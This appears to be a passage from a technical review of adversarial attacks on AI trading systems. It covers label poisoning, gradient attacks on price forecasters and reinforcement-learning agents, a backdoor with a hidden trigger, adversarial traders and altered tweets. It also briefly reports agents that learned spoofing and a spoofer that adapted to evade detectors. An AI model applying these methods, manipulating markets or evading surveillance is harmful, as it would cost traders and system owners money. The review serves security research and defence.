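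The agent knew nothing about the formula, but it found a profitable manipulation strategy when the price's random movements were of medium size. It did better than a conventional method that knew the form of the market's rules but had to estimate the numbers in them. With small random movements, the conventional method did better, and with large ones neither found a way to profit. Since the agent had to end with no holdings and the price had no trend of its own, manipulation was the only way it could expect to make money. The experiment shows that an agent can find such a strategy from limited data, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent would do so if it could also profit honestly.

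A trader's incentive to spoof may depend on its appetite for risk. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) models a market maker that learns its strategy. In the model, the more willing the market maker is to hold unsold shares, the more often its best strategy involves spoofing. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

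In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* also warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could have consequences for the whole financial system. According to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, the report said models might "identify and exploit weaknesses" of other trading firms in ways that set off or amplify large price movements. Even without an outside attacker, a model rewarded only for profit could learn that its owner profits from periods of market stress.

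Six months later, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In June 2026, however, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they all acted alike, and the Bank was researching "kill switches" for them (OECD, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, 2026).

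In October, Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse (Investment Week, *FCA chief*, 2026). By November, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

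## When a wrong forecast costs money, and when it does not

Most of the experiments so far measured damage to the forecast. A wrong forecast costs the owner money only if it changes an order for the worse. Suppose a share costs $100 and the system invests a fixed amount whenever the forecast is more than 1% above that price. Lowering the forecast from $101.20 to $100.90 cancels the purchase, but lowering it from $103 to $101.50, five times as far, leaves the order unchanged.

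Cancelling the purchase doesn't necessarily hurt the victim. If the share then falls to $99, the victim avoids a 1% loss. If it rises to $101, the victim misses a 1% gain, even though the attack reduced the forecast error from 20 cents (a forecast of $101.20) to 10 cents (a forecast of $100.90).

A small attack changes an order only when the forecast was already close to a threshold. Suppose the system's predicted price changes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1%, and an attack lowers each one by 0.1 percentage points. About one decision in twenty changes. Roughly half of these are purchases the system no longer makes, and the rest are new short sales. An attacker who can't see the forecasts or the threshold doesn't know on which days the attack will change a decision.

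### The average cost of one changed trade

Before trading costs, a forecaster that is right with probability p earns an average of (2p − 1)m per trade when the price always moves by a percentage m. If an attack reverses the trade, the average becomes −(2p − 1)m, so the attack costs the victim

2(2p − 1)m

With an accuracy of 53% and price moves of 1%, the original trade earns 0.06% on average, so reversing it costs the victim an average of 0.12%, or $120 on a $100,000 position. A single reversal, however, changes the result by $2,000. The victim is worse off by that amount if the original forecast was right, which happens 53% of the time, and better off by the same amount the other 47% of the time.

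An attack can also cancel a trade or cause an extra one. The table assumes that each completed trade costs 0.02% and that the extra trade is based on a forecast no more accurate than a coin toss.

| Effect of the attack | Average cost to the victim | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a trade | 0.04% | Misses a gain of 0.98% or avoids a loss of 1.02% |
| Reverses a trade | 0.12% | 2% worse or 2% better |
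| Causes an extra trade | 0.02% | Gains 0.98% or loses 1.02% |

Luck can outweigh the expected damage even over hundreds of trades. After 100 reversed trades of $100,000 each, the expected damage is $12,000, but luck typically moves the total by about $20,000 in either direction, so there is about a one-in-four chance that the attack has made the victim richer. The expected damage reaches twice the typical effect of luck only after about 1,100 reversed trades.

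Reversing a trade costs more when the forecaster is more accurate. At 66% accuracy, roughly what Nehemya and colleagues' networks achieved, it costs 0.64% on average, more than five times as much as at 53%. Gallagher and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a side experiment. When they ran their FGSM attack on the network's training data, which it predicted much better than new data, the losses more than doubled.

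### Poisoning the most expensive examples

The formula assumes that every price move is the same size. Real moves vary widely, so a forecaster can be right more than half the time and still lose money if it is wrong about the largest ones. Gallagher and colleagues exploited this in their poisoning experiment.

In Gallagher and colleagues' training data, each 30-day window had a label that gave the right decision, "buy" or "sell". They first trained a network on clean data and used a trading simulation to calculate its profit or loss on each window. They then swapped the labels of the least profitable 10% of windows and trained a new network on the result. They chose 10% because about that share of the windows did disproportionately badly.

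In simulated trading on the test data, the clean network made a profit of $2,748, while the poisoned one lost $915. The value of the network's loss function rose from 2.65 to 5.8, but accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient fell only slightly.

Gallagher and colleagues suggest this happened because accuracy counts every forecast equally, whereas profit depends on how far the price moves. Suppose a network makes 100 trades, 90 with price moves of $1 and ten with moves of $10.

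| | Clean network | Poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 small moves | 48 | 48 |
| Correct on the 10 large moves | 7 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 52% |
| Profit on small moves | $6 | $6 |
| Profit on large moves | $40 | −$20 |
| **Total profit** | **$46** | **−$14** |

Only three forecasts out of 100 have changed, yet a profit has become a loss.

The choice of windows probably made the attack especially harmful. A window loses a lot of money when the clean network predicts the wrong direction before a large price move. Swapping the label makes it match that wrong prediction, so a network trained on the swapped labels learns to repeat the clean network's most expensive mistakes.

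The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the loss came from this choice. Gallagher and colleagues did not train a network on data with a random 10% of labels swapped for comparison. They also compared only one clean network with one poisoned network, each trained from different random starting weights. Their clean networks had already varied considerably between training runs, so some of the $3,663 gap may be due to chance. Training several networks of each type would have shown how much of the gap was chance.

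Gallagher and colleagues argue that swapping labels could be much more cost-effective than altering prices, since the attacker doesn't have to move the market. However, the attacker needs access to the training data and a good substitute for the clean network to find the right windows. A price forecaster's labels are also calculated from later prices, so the owner can easily detect the swaps by recalculating the labels, and would find one in ten wrong. An attacker who changed the stored prices to match the swapped labels would have to make large changes, because the mistakes that lose the most money come before large price moves.

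### Attacks that raised the victim's return

Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, traced the effects of altered inputs through to the trades. They presented their method as a stress test a firm could run on its own model, but it works the same way as a white-box attack.

They built forecasters for eight randomly chosen companies in the S&P 500. Each forecaster used past price changes and 13 numbers summarising the sentiment of tweets about the company to predict a range of possible returns between the opening and the close of trading. The system bought at the opening and sold at the close. A simple strategy bought whenever the expected return was zero or more, and a strict one bought only if the expected return was at least one standard deviation above the recent average.

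The attack altered the 13 sentiment numbers in small steps, keeping each one within its historical range. Deza and colleagues used the gradient to change the predicted range by raising or lowering its mean, widening or narrowing its spread, and making its tails (the extreme outcomes) thinner or thicker. They targeted the predicted range rather than the profit because a tiny change in a forecast usually leaves the order unchanged, which makes the profit's gradient zero.

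The table gives the percentage return on the test data for the software company Autodesk and the car-parts maker BorgWarner.

| Change to the predicted range | Autodesk, simple | Autodesk, strict | BorgWarner, simple | BorgWarner, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11.3 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Higher mean | −8.5 | −6.6 | −4.6 | 4.2 |
| Lower mean | −8.1 | −4.9 | −4.1 | 6.3 |
| Wider spread | −6.9 | −2.3 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
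| Narrower spread | −11.8 | 10.3 | −9.6 | 6.4 |
| Thinner tails | −16.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 3.0 |
| Thicker tails | −12.4 | 3.1 | −6.0 | 5.4 |

All 12 attacks made the forecasts worse on a score that compares the whole predicted range with the actual return, but seven of the 24 trading returns rose. Deza and colleagues explain that a forecast can change without crossing the threshold, that a cancelled trade may have been a losing one, and that an attack can accidentally move a poor forecast in the right direction.

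Their results for the cable company Charter Communications show how an average can mislead. Raising the mean of the predicted range made the simple strategy trade on 74.7% of days instead of 40%, and the average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%. The percentages fit a 95-day test, so the number of trades rose from 38 to 71. The total return was about 12% in both cases. The 33 extra trades together earned roughly nothing, so they would have hurt the owner only through trading costs.

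The strict strategy went from seven trades with an average return of 0.73% to 25 with an average of 0.27%. Deza and colleagues write that its total return fell to a third, but by these figures the average fell to about a third while the total rose from about 5% to nearly 7%.

Deza and colleagues tested increasingly strong attacks on BorgWarner, each widening the spread of the predicted range further. The simple strategy's total return fell from about 5% without an attack to 3%, 2% and finally −15%. In the table above, however, a wider spread doubled the same strategy's return on the same stock. A few trades may explain the difference. BorgWarner's share price typically moved by about 2% between open and close, so changing any five trades could easily shift the total return by four percentage points.

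Deza and colleagues also tested versions that varied the size of each investment using the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's capital to bet:

f = W − (1 − W)/R

Here f is the share of capital to invest, W is the share of trades that make money, and R is the ratio of gains to losses. If gains and losses are equally large, f is 6% when 53% of trades make money and 2% when 51% do. Under attack, these cautious versions returned between −2.3% and 5.2% on the two stocks. However, all four had already lost small amounts on clean data, so there were no profits for the attack to wipe out.

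### How one changed order affects later ones

Deza and colleagues' system held only cash at the end of each day. Many systems keep shares for longer, so a changed order also affects how much cash is left for later orders. Suppose a system with $1 million puts $100,000 into each signal and already holds nine positions. A false forecast makes it buy a tenth, which then neither gains nor loses. The next day the forecaster recommends another share, but the account has no cash left. The attack has cost the owner $8,000 if that share rises 8%, and saved $8,000 if it falls 8%.

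A small change to the data that has a large effect on an account's final balance has usually changed several later trades as well. Compounding alone has a much smaller effect. If an attack costs an account $1,000 and the account then grows by 25%, the final shortfall is $1,250.

Those later trades are no worse on average, as long as the forecaster is receiving correct data again. The attacked account and an unattacked copy of it hold different shares for a while, but the same forecaster chose both sets with the same skill. Over several months, their balances could diverge by several percentage points in either direction. The average cost of the attack would be much smaller, because it comes only from the trades that the false data changed directly and the cash they tied up.

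### Changing one price on one day

In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) attacked a system of this kind with what they call ephemeral perturbations. These are small changes to the price data a trading system receives, each confined to a single time step, which was one day in this case.

Apruzzese and Rizvani found five relevant papers in their search of earlier research. Rizvani and colleagues later gave the number as six, without explaining the difference. Five of those six are the studies of price forecasters by Dang-Nhu et al., Mode and Hoque, Goldblum et al., Nehemya et al., and Gallagher et al. The sixth attacked a portfolio manager trained by reinforcement learning. For their 2026 paper, Rizvani and colleagues searched about 25,000 more papers, mostly from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and found no other relevant ones.

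The count is low partly because the search concentrated on leading venues. The count omits Deza and colleagues' study and Miot's simulated market. Apruzzese and Rizvani's complaint that earlier work concentrated on the model is generally fair, although both Gallagher and colleagues and Dang-Nhu and colleagues simulated trading.

The attacker in the new study alters prices on their way from the broker to the trading system, using changes that look like transmission errors. Without access to the forecaster or the rules that turn its forecasts into trades, the attacker can't work out which day's price to change or by how much, and can only hope to do some damage.

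The target was the 38-stock LSTM system described earlier, which gained 25% without an attack. The simulation covered 666 days, and the researchers tested an attack on each one. They also asked seven practitioners whether the design was realistic.

The trial mentioned earlier, in which one slightly altered price barely changed the forecasts but reduced the final profit, was not unusual. Across the study, more than 60% of the perturbations led to a lower final return than the system earned without an attack.

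In the other 38% of trials, the final return either stayed the same or rose, but Apruzzese and Rizvani's summary of the project doesn't give separate figures for the two outcomes. If the return stayed the same in all of them, then every attack that changed the return lowered it. If it rose in all of them, the attacker did only a little better than chance, with 62% of attacks lowering the return.

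The sizes of the changes matter too. If 62 attacks each lower the victim's return by 0.1 percentage points and 38 each raise it by 0.2, most attacks do harm, but the victim's average return rises. Some changes may also be trivial. A slightly different price can make a system buy 498 shares instead of 497, which alters the final balance by a few dollars and still counts as a lower or higher return.

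Such small changes affected the final return surprisingly often. In the bell-curve example, shifting a forecast by 0.1 points altered only one decision in twenty. Possibly the altered price stays in the system's records. Rizvani and colleagues report that the 2025 system based each forecast on the previous 50 days. If it kept the false price, that price would enter 50 successive forecasts and could push any of them across a threshold.

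The summary mentions no trials with harmless random changes. These would be especially informative here because the attacker has so little information that the attack is close to a random error. The finding may therefore be better evidence of how the system copes with bad data than of what a skilled attacker could achieve. That is still useful to an owner, since brokers and data suppliers also make mistakes by accident.

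Random changes might also lower the return more than half the time. Suppose a strategy typically returns 18% over a period, and small accidents of timing move the result by about six percentage points in either direction. If the developers test a run that returns 25%, that run was lucky. A random change that thoroughly reshuffles its later trades would lower the return in almost nine cases out of ten. Researchers are likely to pick a lucky run if they try several designs and attack the one that made the most money.

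### What a test of the whole system needs

A test of how much money an attack loses should target a strategy that is profitable without the attack. The simple strategy for Autodesk lost 11.3% on clean data while the share price rose 18%. An attack that cancelled every trade would have prevented that loss, so attacks on this strategy show little about lost profits.

The gains also have to exceed realistic costs. Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov re-examined machine-learning strategies for picking stocks, allowing for trading costs, the tendency of strategies to earn less after publication, and the more liquid markets that followed the switch from fractional to decimal prices. Together these adjustments cut performance by about 57% on average, though the more sophisticated strategies remained profitable, particularly those that used LSTMs. Trading costs can also change the result of an attack, since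 an attack may cancel trades and save their costs, or cause extra trades and add to them.

Simulated orders should fill at prices a trader could actually get. Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) sent millions of orders to two cryptocurrency exchanges, Bybit and Binance, and compared the results with those expected from the latest order-book data. The two often differed, partly because the exchanges sent order-book updates only intermittently. A backtest that fills every order at the displayed price could therefore show profits that neither the clean system nor the attacked one would make. This matters most for fast systems that earn very little on each trade.

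Researchers should run each attacked backtest alongside a clean one with the same market data, starting cash, trading costs and trained model. Any difference in their results then comes from the altered input. A poisoning attack requires training a new model, and training involves chance, so researchers would have to train several clean and several poisoned models and compare the two groups.

If the attacker can't predict which day's attack will do the most damage, the test should cover every combination of stock and day. With 38 stocks and 666 days, there are 25,308. If the attacks did no harm on average and typically moved the final return by one percentage point in either direction, the worst of that many independent trials would still cost the victim about four points, so reporting only that trial would make an attack with no average effect look dangerous.

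Published results should include the average change in return, how widely the changes vary, and the share of trials in which the return fell, rose or stayed the same. The average should keep its sign. If half the attacks lower the return by two points and half raise it by two, the average change is zero, but the average size of the change is two points. Rizvani and colleagues reported both measures in their 2026 study of altered headlines. The study also used a profitable system, trading costs and paired backtests for every stock and day with news, but the test they describe has no random control.

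Each trial also needs a random control of the same size. For an attack on prices, the researchers could alter the same stock's price by the same amount on the same day, but choose the direction by tossing a coin. For a poisoning attack, they could swap the same number of labels at random.

Thousands of trials on one price history are also weaker evidence than they appear. An attack on Monday and another on Tuesday may cancel the same purchase, and the account in each trial then faces the same later prices. If that stock happens to double, dozens of trials may record a large loss for the same reason. Repeating the test on other periods and other groups of stocks would show whether the damage depended on a few unusual events.

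## Attacks on trading agents trained by reinforcement learning

The models described so far predict a price, and fixed rules determine the trade. In some automated trading systems, a neural network chooses the trade itself. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method that Tsaknaki and colleagues used in their simulated market. An attacker can target this network's decisions directly, and changing one also changes the information the network receives next.

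### A trader that learns from rewards

Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, attacked a simple agent that trades on one-minute price records from the Russian stock market and can hold at most one share. Before each decision, the agent's network reads its state, which consists of the high, low and closing prices for each of the last ten minutes (relative to that minute's opening price), whether the agent holds a share, and the profit or loss on that share. The policy is the rule that turns the state into one of three actions: buy, wait or sell. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which is the percentage gain when it sells, minus a commission on every trade.

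The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates a value for each action and takes the action with the highest one. The value counts later rewards as well as the immediate one:

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best action in the next state

Here γ is slightly below 1 (0.99 for this agent), so later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent buys at $200, sells ten minutes later at $203, and pays 0.1% commission each time. The reward is −0.1 for the purchase and 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 for the sale. The network's correct prediction for the value of the purchase would then be −0.1 + 0.99¹⁰ × 1.4, or about 1.17.

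If a false price stops that purchase, the agent holds no share in its next state, and selling does nothing until it buys one. But it decides again a minute later, and if the data are then correct, it might buy at $200.40 and lose only 0.2% compared with the original plan. A changed action affects later states, but the agent can often repair much of the damage.

### Applying FGSM to a policy

FGSM changes inputs to increase a loss, but a trading agent trained by reinforcement learning has no list of correct trades from which to calculate one. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, solved this by treating the network's preferred action as the correct answer. If the policy gives each action a probability, FGSM changes the inputs to make the preferred action less likely.

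A DQN gives values instead of probabilities, and a tiny change in the inputs rarely alters which value is highest, so the gradient of its choice is almost always zero. Huang and colleagues therefore used the softmax function to convert the values into probabilities:

probability of action a = e^(value of a) / sum of e^(value) over all actions

For example, if the values are 0.20 for buying, 0.15 for waiting and −0.10 for selling, the probabilities are about 37%, 35% and 28%. The attacker uses FGSM to try to lower the 37%. If the altered prices lower the value of buying to 0.16 and raise the value of waiting to 0.17, the agent waits. The attacker uses the probabilities only to calculate the gradient, and the agent still picks the action with the highest value.

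Huang and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations on agents that played four Atari video games. Changing each pixel by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut an agent's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image can't record a change that small. DQNs were more vulnerable than agents trained by two other methods. Perturbations computed using a separately trained agent also worked, but less well.

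### Choosing when to attack

The action values also give the expected cost of changing one decision. If the values are accurate and the agent receives correct data afterwards, the cost is the value of the best action minus the value of the action the agent took. In the example above, that is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 percentage points, or $50 on a $100,000 position. The easiest decisions to change are those where the best actions have nearly equal values, so changing one costs the victim little.

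An attacker who can read the values an agent assigns to its actions can time attacks to do more damage. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation* (Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this. A value-function attack occurs when the best action's value exceeds a threshold, which suggests that the agent is close to a reward. A strategically timed attack occurs when the gap between the highest and lowest values is large, and it limits the total number of attacks.

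The perturbation itself can also be designed to cause long-term harm. Many agents have two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their long-term value. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version of FGSM that pushes the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns a low value. The tests used a simulated running robot, not a trading agent.

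Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Management Strategy*, trained one reinforcement-learning agent to attack another that divides its capital among several assets. The victim uses price data that include the best buying and selling offers. The attacker alters these data, learning when to make changes and how large they should be. It was over 30% more effective at reducing the portfolio's value than FGSM and its iterative version. This figure compares the attacks and is not the portfolio's percentage loss.

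### False prices for a simple agent

Faghan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the agent's weights and controls the data in transit to it. They argue that interception is plausible, citing a 2018 security review in which 64% of trading applications used unencrypted connections. They also note that an attacker without the weights could watch the agent trade for long enough to train a copy, then use the copy to calculate the attack.

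At each step, the attacker changed only the newest one-minute record. Using FGSM, the attacker started with changes of 0.01% of the opening price and increased them, up to 0.1%, until the agent chose a different action. In one successful attack, the price had fallen 0.35% within the minute and closed at its low. For a share that opened at $200, the low and close would both be $199.29, and the attack would change them to a low of $199.10 and a close of $199.50. The program kept the closing price between the high and the low, so each record looked possible on its own.

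Faghan and colleagues also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a different decision. The table shows the results when the attacker tried to alter all 31,779 decisions.

| Attack | Changed to any other action | Changed to the action with the lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 50% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41% | 3% |

FGSM did better even though Carlini-Wagner is normally the stronger method. To save computing time, Faghan and colleagues allowed Carlini-Wagner only 100 coarse steps per attack. Carlini-Wagner could also make large changes. In one case it cut a one-minute price rise from 0.71% to 0.02%, a change almost seven times FGSM's limit.

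When FGSM attacked only about 1% of the agent's decisions, it changed 98% of those it attacked. Its success rate was lower under constant attack, possibly because successful alterations stayed in the ten-minute window and affected later attempts. The agent's total reward fell under attack, and Faghan and colleagues report harm even when attacks were infrequent.

The simplest attack by Faghan and colleagues delays the newest record by one step, so the agent acts on old data. An attacker could cause this delay by flooding a connection with traffic, without knowing anything about the model. The delay also reduced the agent's reward, which suggests that some of the damage from false prices comes from the agent losing its newest information rather than from the calculated direction of the price changes. Faghan and colleagues did not test random changes of the same size, which would have helped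 to separate the two effects.

### A lower reward and a richer account

The second target came from TensorTrade, an open-source framework that people use to build agents for real trading. The agent started with $10,000 and ten bitcoins and traded on hourly data from early 2020. For each of the last 20 hours, it read the change in price and two technical indicators calculated from past prices. It could wait, or buy or sell with different trade sizes and exit rules, for a total of 181 possible actions.

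This agent was much harder to mislead. Faghan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the type of action, for example from buying to selling. FGSM succeeded in 6 of 242 attempts, and Carlini-Wagner in 6 of 246. When the attacker targeted a specific one of the 181 actions, neither method ever produced it, although the agent sometimes chose another action of the same type as the target.

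Some of the changes were also large. In one record, the attack turned a one-hour price fall of 0.02% into a fall of 3%. The attacker altered the three features separately, so there may be no price history that would produce all three altered values. Someone who controlled only the price feed therefore might not be able to carry out this attack.

The agent's reward was based on the Sharpe ratio. When the account's value barely changes, the standard deviation in the ratio's denominator is close to zero, so the ratio becomes very large. This probably explains why the total reward exceeded 100 million in a test of about 250 hours. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack removed most of that reward, but the account's net worth stayed between about $20 below and $60 above that of an unattacked account.

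Untargeted FGSM cost the account about $250 at worst, while targeted attacks cost it up to about $2,000 with FGSM and $1,400 with Carlini-Wagner. At bitcoin's price at the start of 2020, the account was worth roughly $80,000, so the worst loss was about 2.5%. Faghan and colleagues warn that traders who watch only the reward may miss damage to their portfolio. Their results also show that the reward can collapse without the owner losing money.

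### A backdoor planted during training

An attacker with access to the training computer can plant a backdoor in an agent. The agent behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its data, and then it takes the action the attacker chose. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) tested such a backdoor on six tasks, including bitcoin trading.

The *SleeperNets* backdoor attack alters a few of the recorded steps after the agent finishes a training episode. It adds the trigger to the state and replaces the reward with a bonus if the agent took the attacker's target action, or a penalty if it didn't. Earlier backdoors used fixed bonuses and penalties, which can fail because later rewards outweigh the bonus or because the agent changes its normal behaviour to collect more bonuses. *SleeperNets* avoids both problems by subtracting the estimated later rewards from the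 altered step's reward and then correcting the reward of the step before it.

When Rathbun and colleagues added the trigger to every observation in a clean run of the bitcoin task, the agent took the attacker's chosen action 100% of the time, compared with 97.5% and 38.8% for versions of two earlier attacks. Without the trigger, the agent earned as much on average as one trained on clean data, so an ordinary backtest would not reveal the backdoor. The attack altered as few as six observations per million.

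Rathbun and colleagues did not measure how much money the trigger would cost the owner. The attacker would also have to get the trigger into the live data, and a price pattern used as a trigger would have to be one that the market rarely produced by chance. Rathbun and colleagues recommend training agents on isolated computers and note that the altered rewards can become unusually large, which might reveal the attack.

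### An adversary that only trades

Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, argue that attacks like FGSM are unrealistic against trading agents because outsiders can't access a trading firm's model. Their adversary is another reinforcement-learning agent with no access to the victim's model or data feed. It trades in the same simulated market and can influence the victim only through its effect on that market. Its network combines convolutional and fully connected layers.

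They tested it against three victims: a baseline agent, an ensemble (a system that combines several models), and trading software developed by an industrial partner. The table gives averages over three configurations of the simulated market. The second column applies each reduction to a profit of $1,000.

| Victim | Reduction in potential profit | What becomes of a $1,000 profit | Adversary's budget per $100 used by the victim |
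|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 139.4% | Loss of $394 | $19 |
| Ensemble | 93.7% | Profit of $63 | $35 |
| Partner's software | 85.5% | Profit of $145 | $60 |

The last column depends on how one reads the published figures. Ataiefard and Hemmati report that the adversary used 427.77%, 187.16% and 66.97% less budget than the victims, but a reduction cannot exceed 100%. The figures make sense if they mean that the victims used that much more than the adversary. On that reading, the baseline agent used about 5.3 times the adversary's budget.

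The victims' rewards fell by 214.17% on average, a larger drop than in any of the three profits. As with the TensorTrade agent, the drop in reward is a poor measure of the money lost. A percentage reduction also looks large when the original profit was small.

The adversary's cost depends on whether its trades made or lost money overall. The budget does not measure this, because money spent on shares comes back when the adversary sells them.

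Any extra trader might reduce the victim's profit just by competing for the same trades. In Miot's simulation, random orders caused most of the damage. The fairest test of Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary would therefore compare it with an extra trader in the same market that had the same budget but wasn't trained to do harm.

### What simulated markets leave out

Faghan and colleagues used real prices but gave the attacker access that few outsiders could get. Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary is much more realistic because it needs only a trading account, but its success depends on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one.

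An agent that learns by trial and error also needs a lot of practice. In a simulation, it can trade against the same victim repeatedly at no cost. In a real market, every failed attempt would cost money, and the victim's owner might retrain the system or switch it off in the meantime. An attacker could practise on a substitute instead, but the substitute would have to react to orders the way the victim does.

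The other traders in a simulation are only models of real traders, a problem that *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) discusses for ABIDES, a widely used simulator that fills an exchange with programmed traders. The simulated market reacts to an agent's orders, unlike a replay of historical data, but the agent can learn only from these imitations. An adversary might succeed by exploiting a flaw in them.

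*TradeGauntlet* (2026) addresses part of the problem with several kinds of test. It trains adversaries to split orders to get past a trading system's compliance controls. Its order book is too simple to reproduce the usual statistical patterns of real markets, so the tests also replay real price paths and use the ABIDES simulator to check how prices respond to orders.

Other recent work confirms that agents can learn manipulation in simulated markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in ABIDES in which an agent rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing once it could place and cancel limit orders. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes another in which an agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. These agents misled the market in general for profit, whereas Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary was designed to harm a particular trading system.

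Several successors train a trading agent against an adversary to make it more robust. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) uses an adversary that makes market conditions harder for a market maker, and *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) uses one that alters economic conditions such as those measured by macroeconomic indicators. Both adversaries have powers no real trader has, so they are better suited to preparing an agent for difficult markets than to estimating what an attacker could do.

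A simulation without market surveillance also makes an adversary's task easier, because the adversary doesn't have to disguise its orders from a detector. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer adapted its orders to evade increasingly refined detectors. The spoofer could avoid detection, but its disguised orders misled other traders less effectively.

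## Altered tweets and headlines

Many trading systems use news or social media as well as prices, and outsiders can change text more easily than prices. The Emulex press release and the hacked AP tweet made false claims that misled people as well as programs. The attacks described here instead change the visible message only slightly or not at all.

### From headline to order

The news-reading system that Rizvani and colleagues built first identifies which company a headline is about. A language model receives the headline and a list of the ten stocks the system trades, and returns one of them or "unrecognized". The system can't rely on the search term, because a search for Microsoft may return a headline about Nvidia.

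FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, then scores the headline from −1 to 1. The system averages each stock's scores by day before taking the seven-day average described earlier. It combines that average, s, with the expected price change Δ:

signal = w₁ × Δ + w₂ × s

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, but the two inputs have very different scales. An expected rise of 1% enters the formula as 0.01, while moderately good news might have a sentiment score of 0.3. Even if sentiment has only a tenth of the weight, it contributes 0.03 to the signal, while the price forecast contributes 0.009.

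The averaging gives some protection. If a stock has nine headlines a day, changing one score from 1 to −1 lowers the seven-day average by only 2/63, or about 0.03. An attacker who alters all nine lowers it by 0.29, and the false scores stay in the average for a week.

### Why gradients don't work directly on words

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate how to change those numbers to increase the model's error, as FGSM does with prices. But the attacker has to publish words, and as *Elephant in the Room* (2020) points out, an altered embedding doesn't necessarily correspond to a real word. Suppose the embedding of "profit" begins 0.80, 0.30 and FGSM changes those numbers to 0.75 and 0.35. The nearest real word is probably still "profit", so choosing the nearest word would undo the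 attack.

It's also hard to define a small change to text. A price change of 0.02% is clearly small, but Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, note that inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Deza and colleagues avoided both problems by altering the numbers that summarised the tweets, but an attacker who can only post tweets can't do that.

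Many text attacks try out replacement words and keep those that do the most damage. Guo and colleagues used gradients instead. Their method gives every word in the vocabulary a probability at each position and feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings. The probabilities can change gradually, so the attacker can adjust them by following the gradient and then draw real words from the result. The method also penalises unnatural sentences and changes of meaning. It cut accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 95.1% to 2.5% for BERT, the general language model that FinBERT is based on.

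### One changed word in a tweet

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. One was Stocknet, an existing academic model. The other two, FinGRU and FinLSTM, process the same information with a GRU and an LSTM. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016, with 1,408 test cases.

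Twitter users couldn't edit other people's posts, so the simulated attacker posted a quote tweet that repeated a real tweet with a word changed. The forecasting model received both the original and the altered copy. The attacker chose which tweet to copy, which word to replace and which near-synonym to use. A budget limited the number of copied tweets and replaced words, and the main test allowed one of each.

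Xie and colleagues searched for the best combination in two ways. The joint method replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1, adjusts all the numbers together using PGD, and then keeps the tweet and word with the highest numbers. The greedy method alternates between the choices, looking for the tweet and word that increase the model's loss the most. An attack counted as successful if it changed a correct forecast.

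| Model | Random attack | Joint search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

The search was two to four times as effective as a random attack against Stocknet and FinGRU, but neither search was even twice as effective against FinLSTM. When the attacker deleted a word instead of replacing it, the search was no better than chance against FinLSTM. Allowing more tweets and words helped only slightly. Replacing the original tweet worked much better than adding a second one.

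Xie and colleagues attacked only correct forecasts, but a live attacker couldn't tell in advance which forecasts would be correct. If a forecaster is right 60% of the time, flipping 16.8% of its correct forecasts lowers its accuracy to about 50%. If the attack also flips wrong forecasts at the same rate, accuracy falls only to about 57%.

Some of the altered tweets had odd wording or changed the original meaning. In one, the search changed "filled in" to "exercised in", which a careful reader would notice. In another, it replaced the word "Buy" in a list of recommended stocks with "unsettled". That removed the recommendation, so a less optimistic prediction might have been a correct response to the new text.

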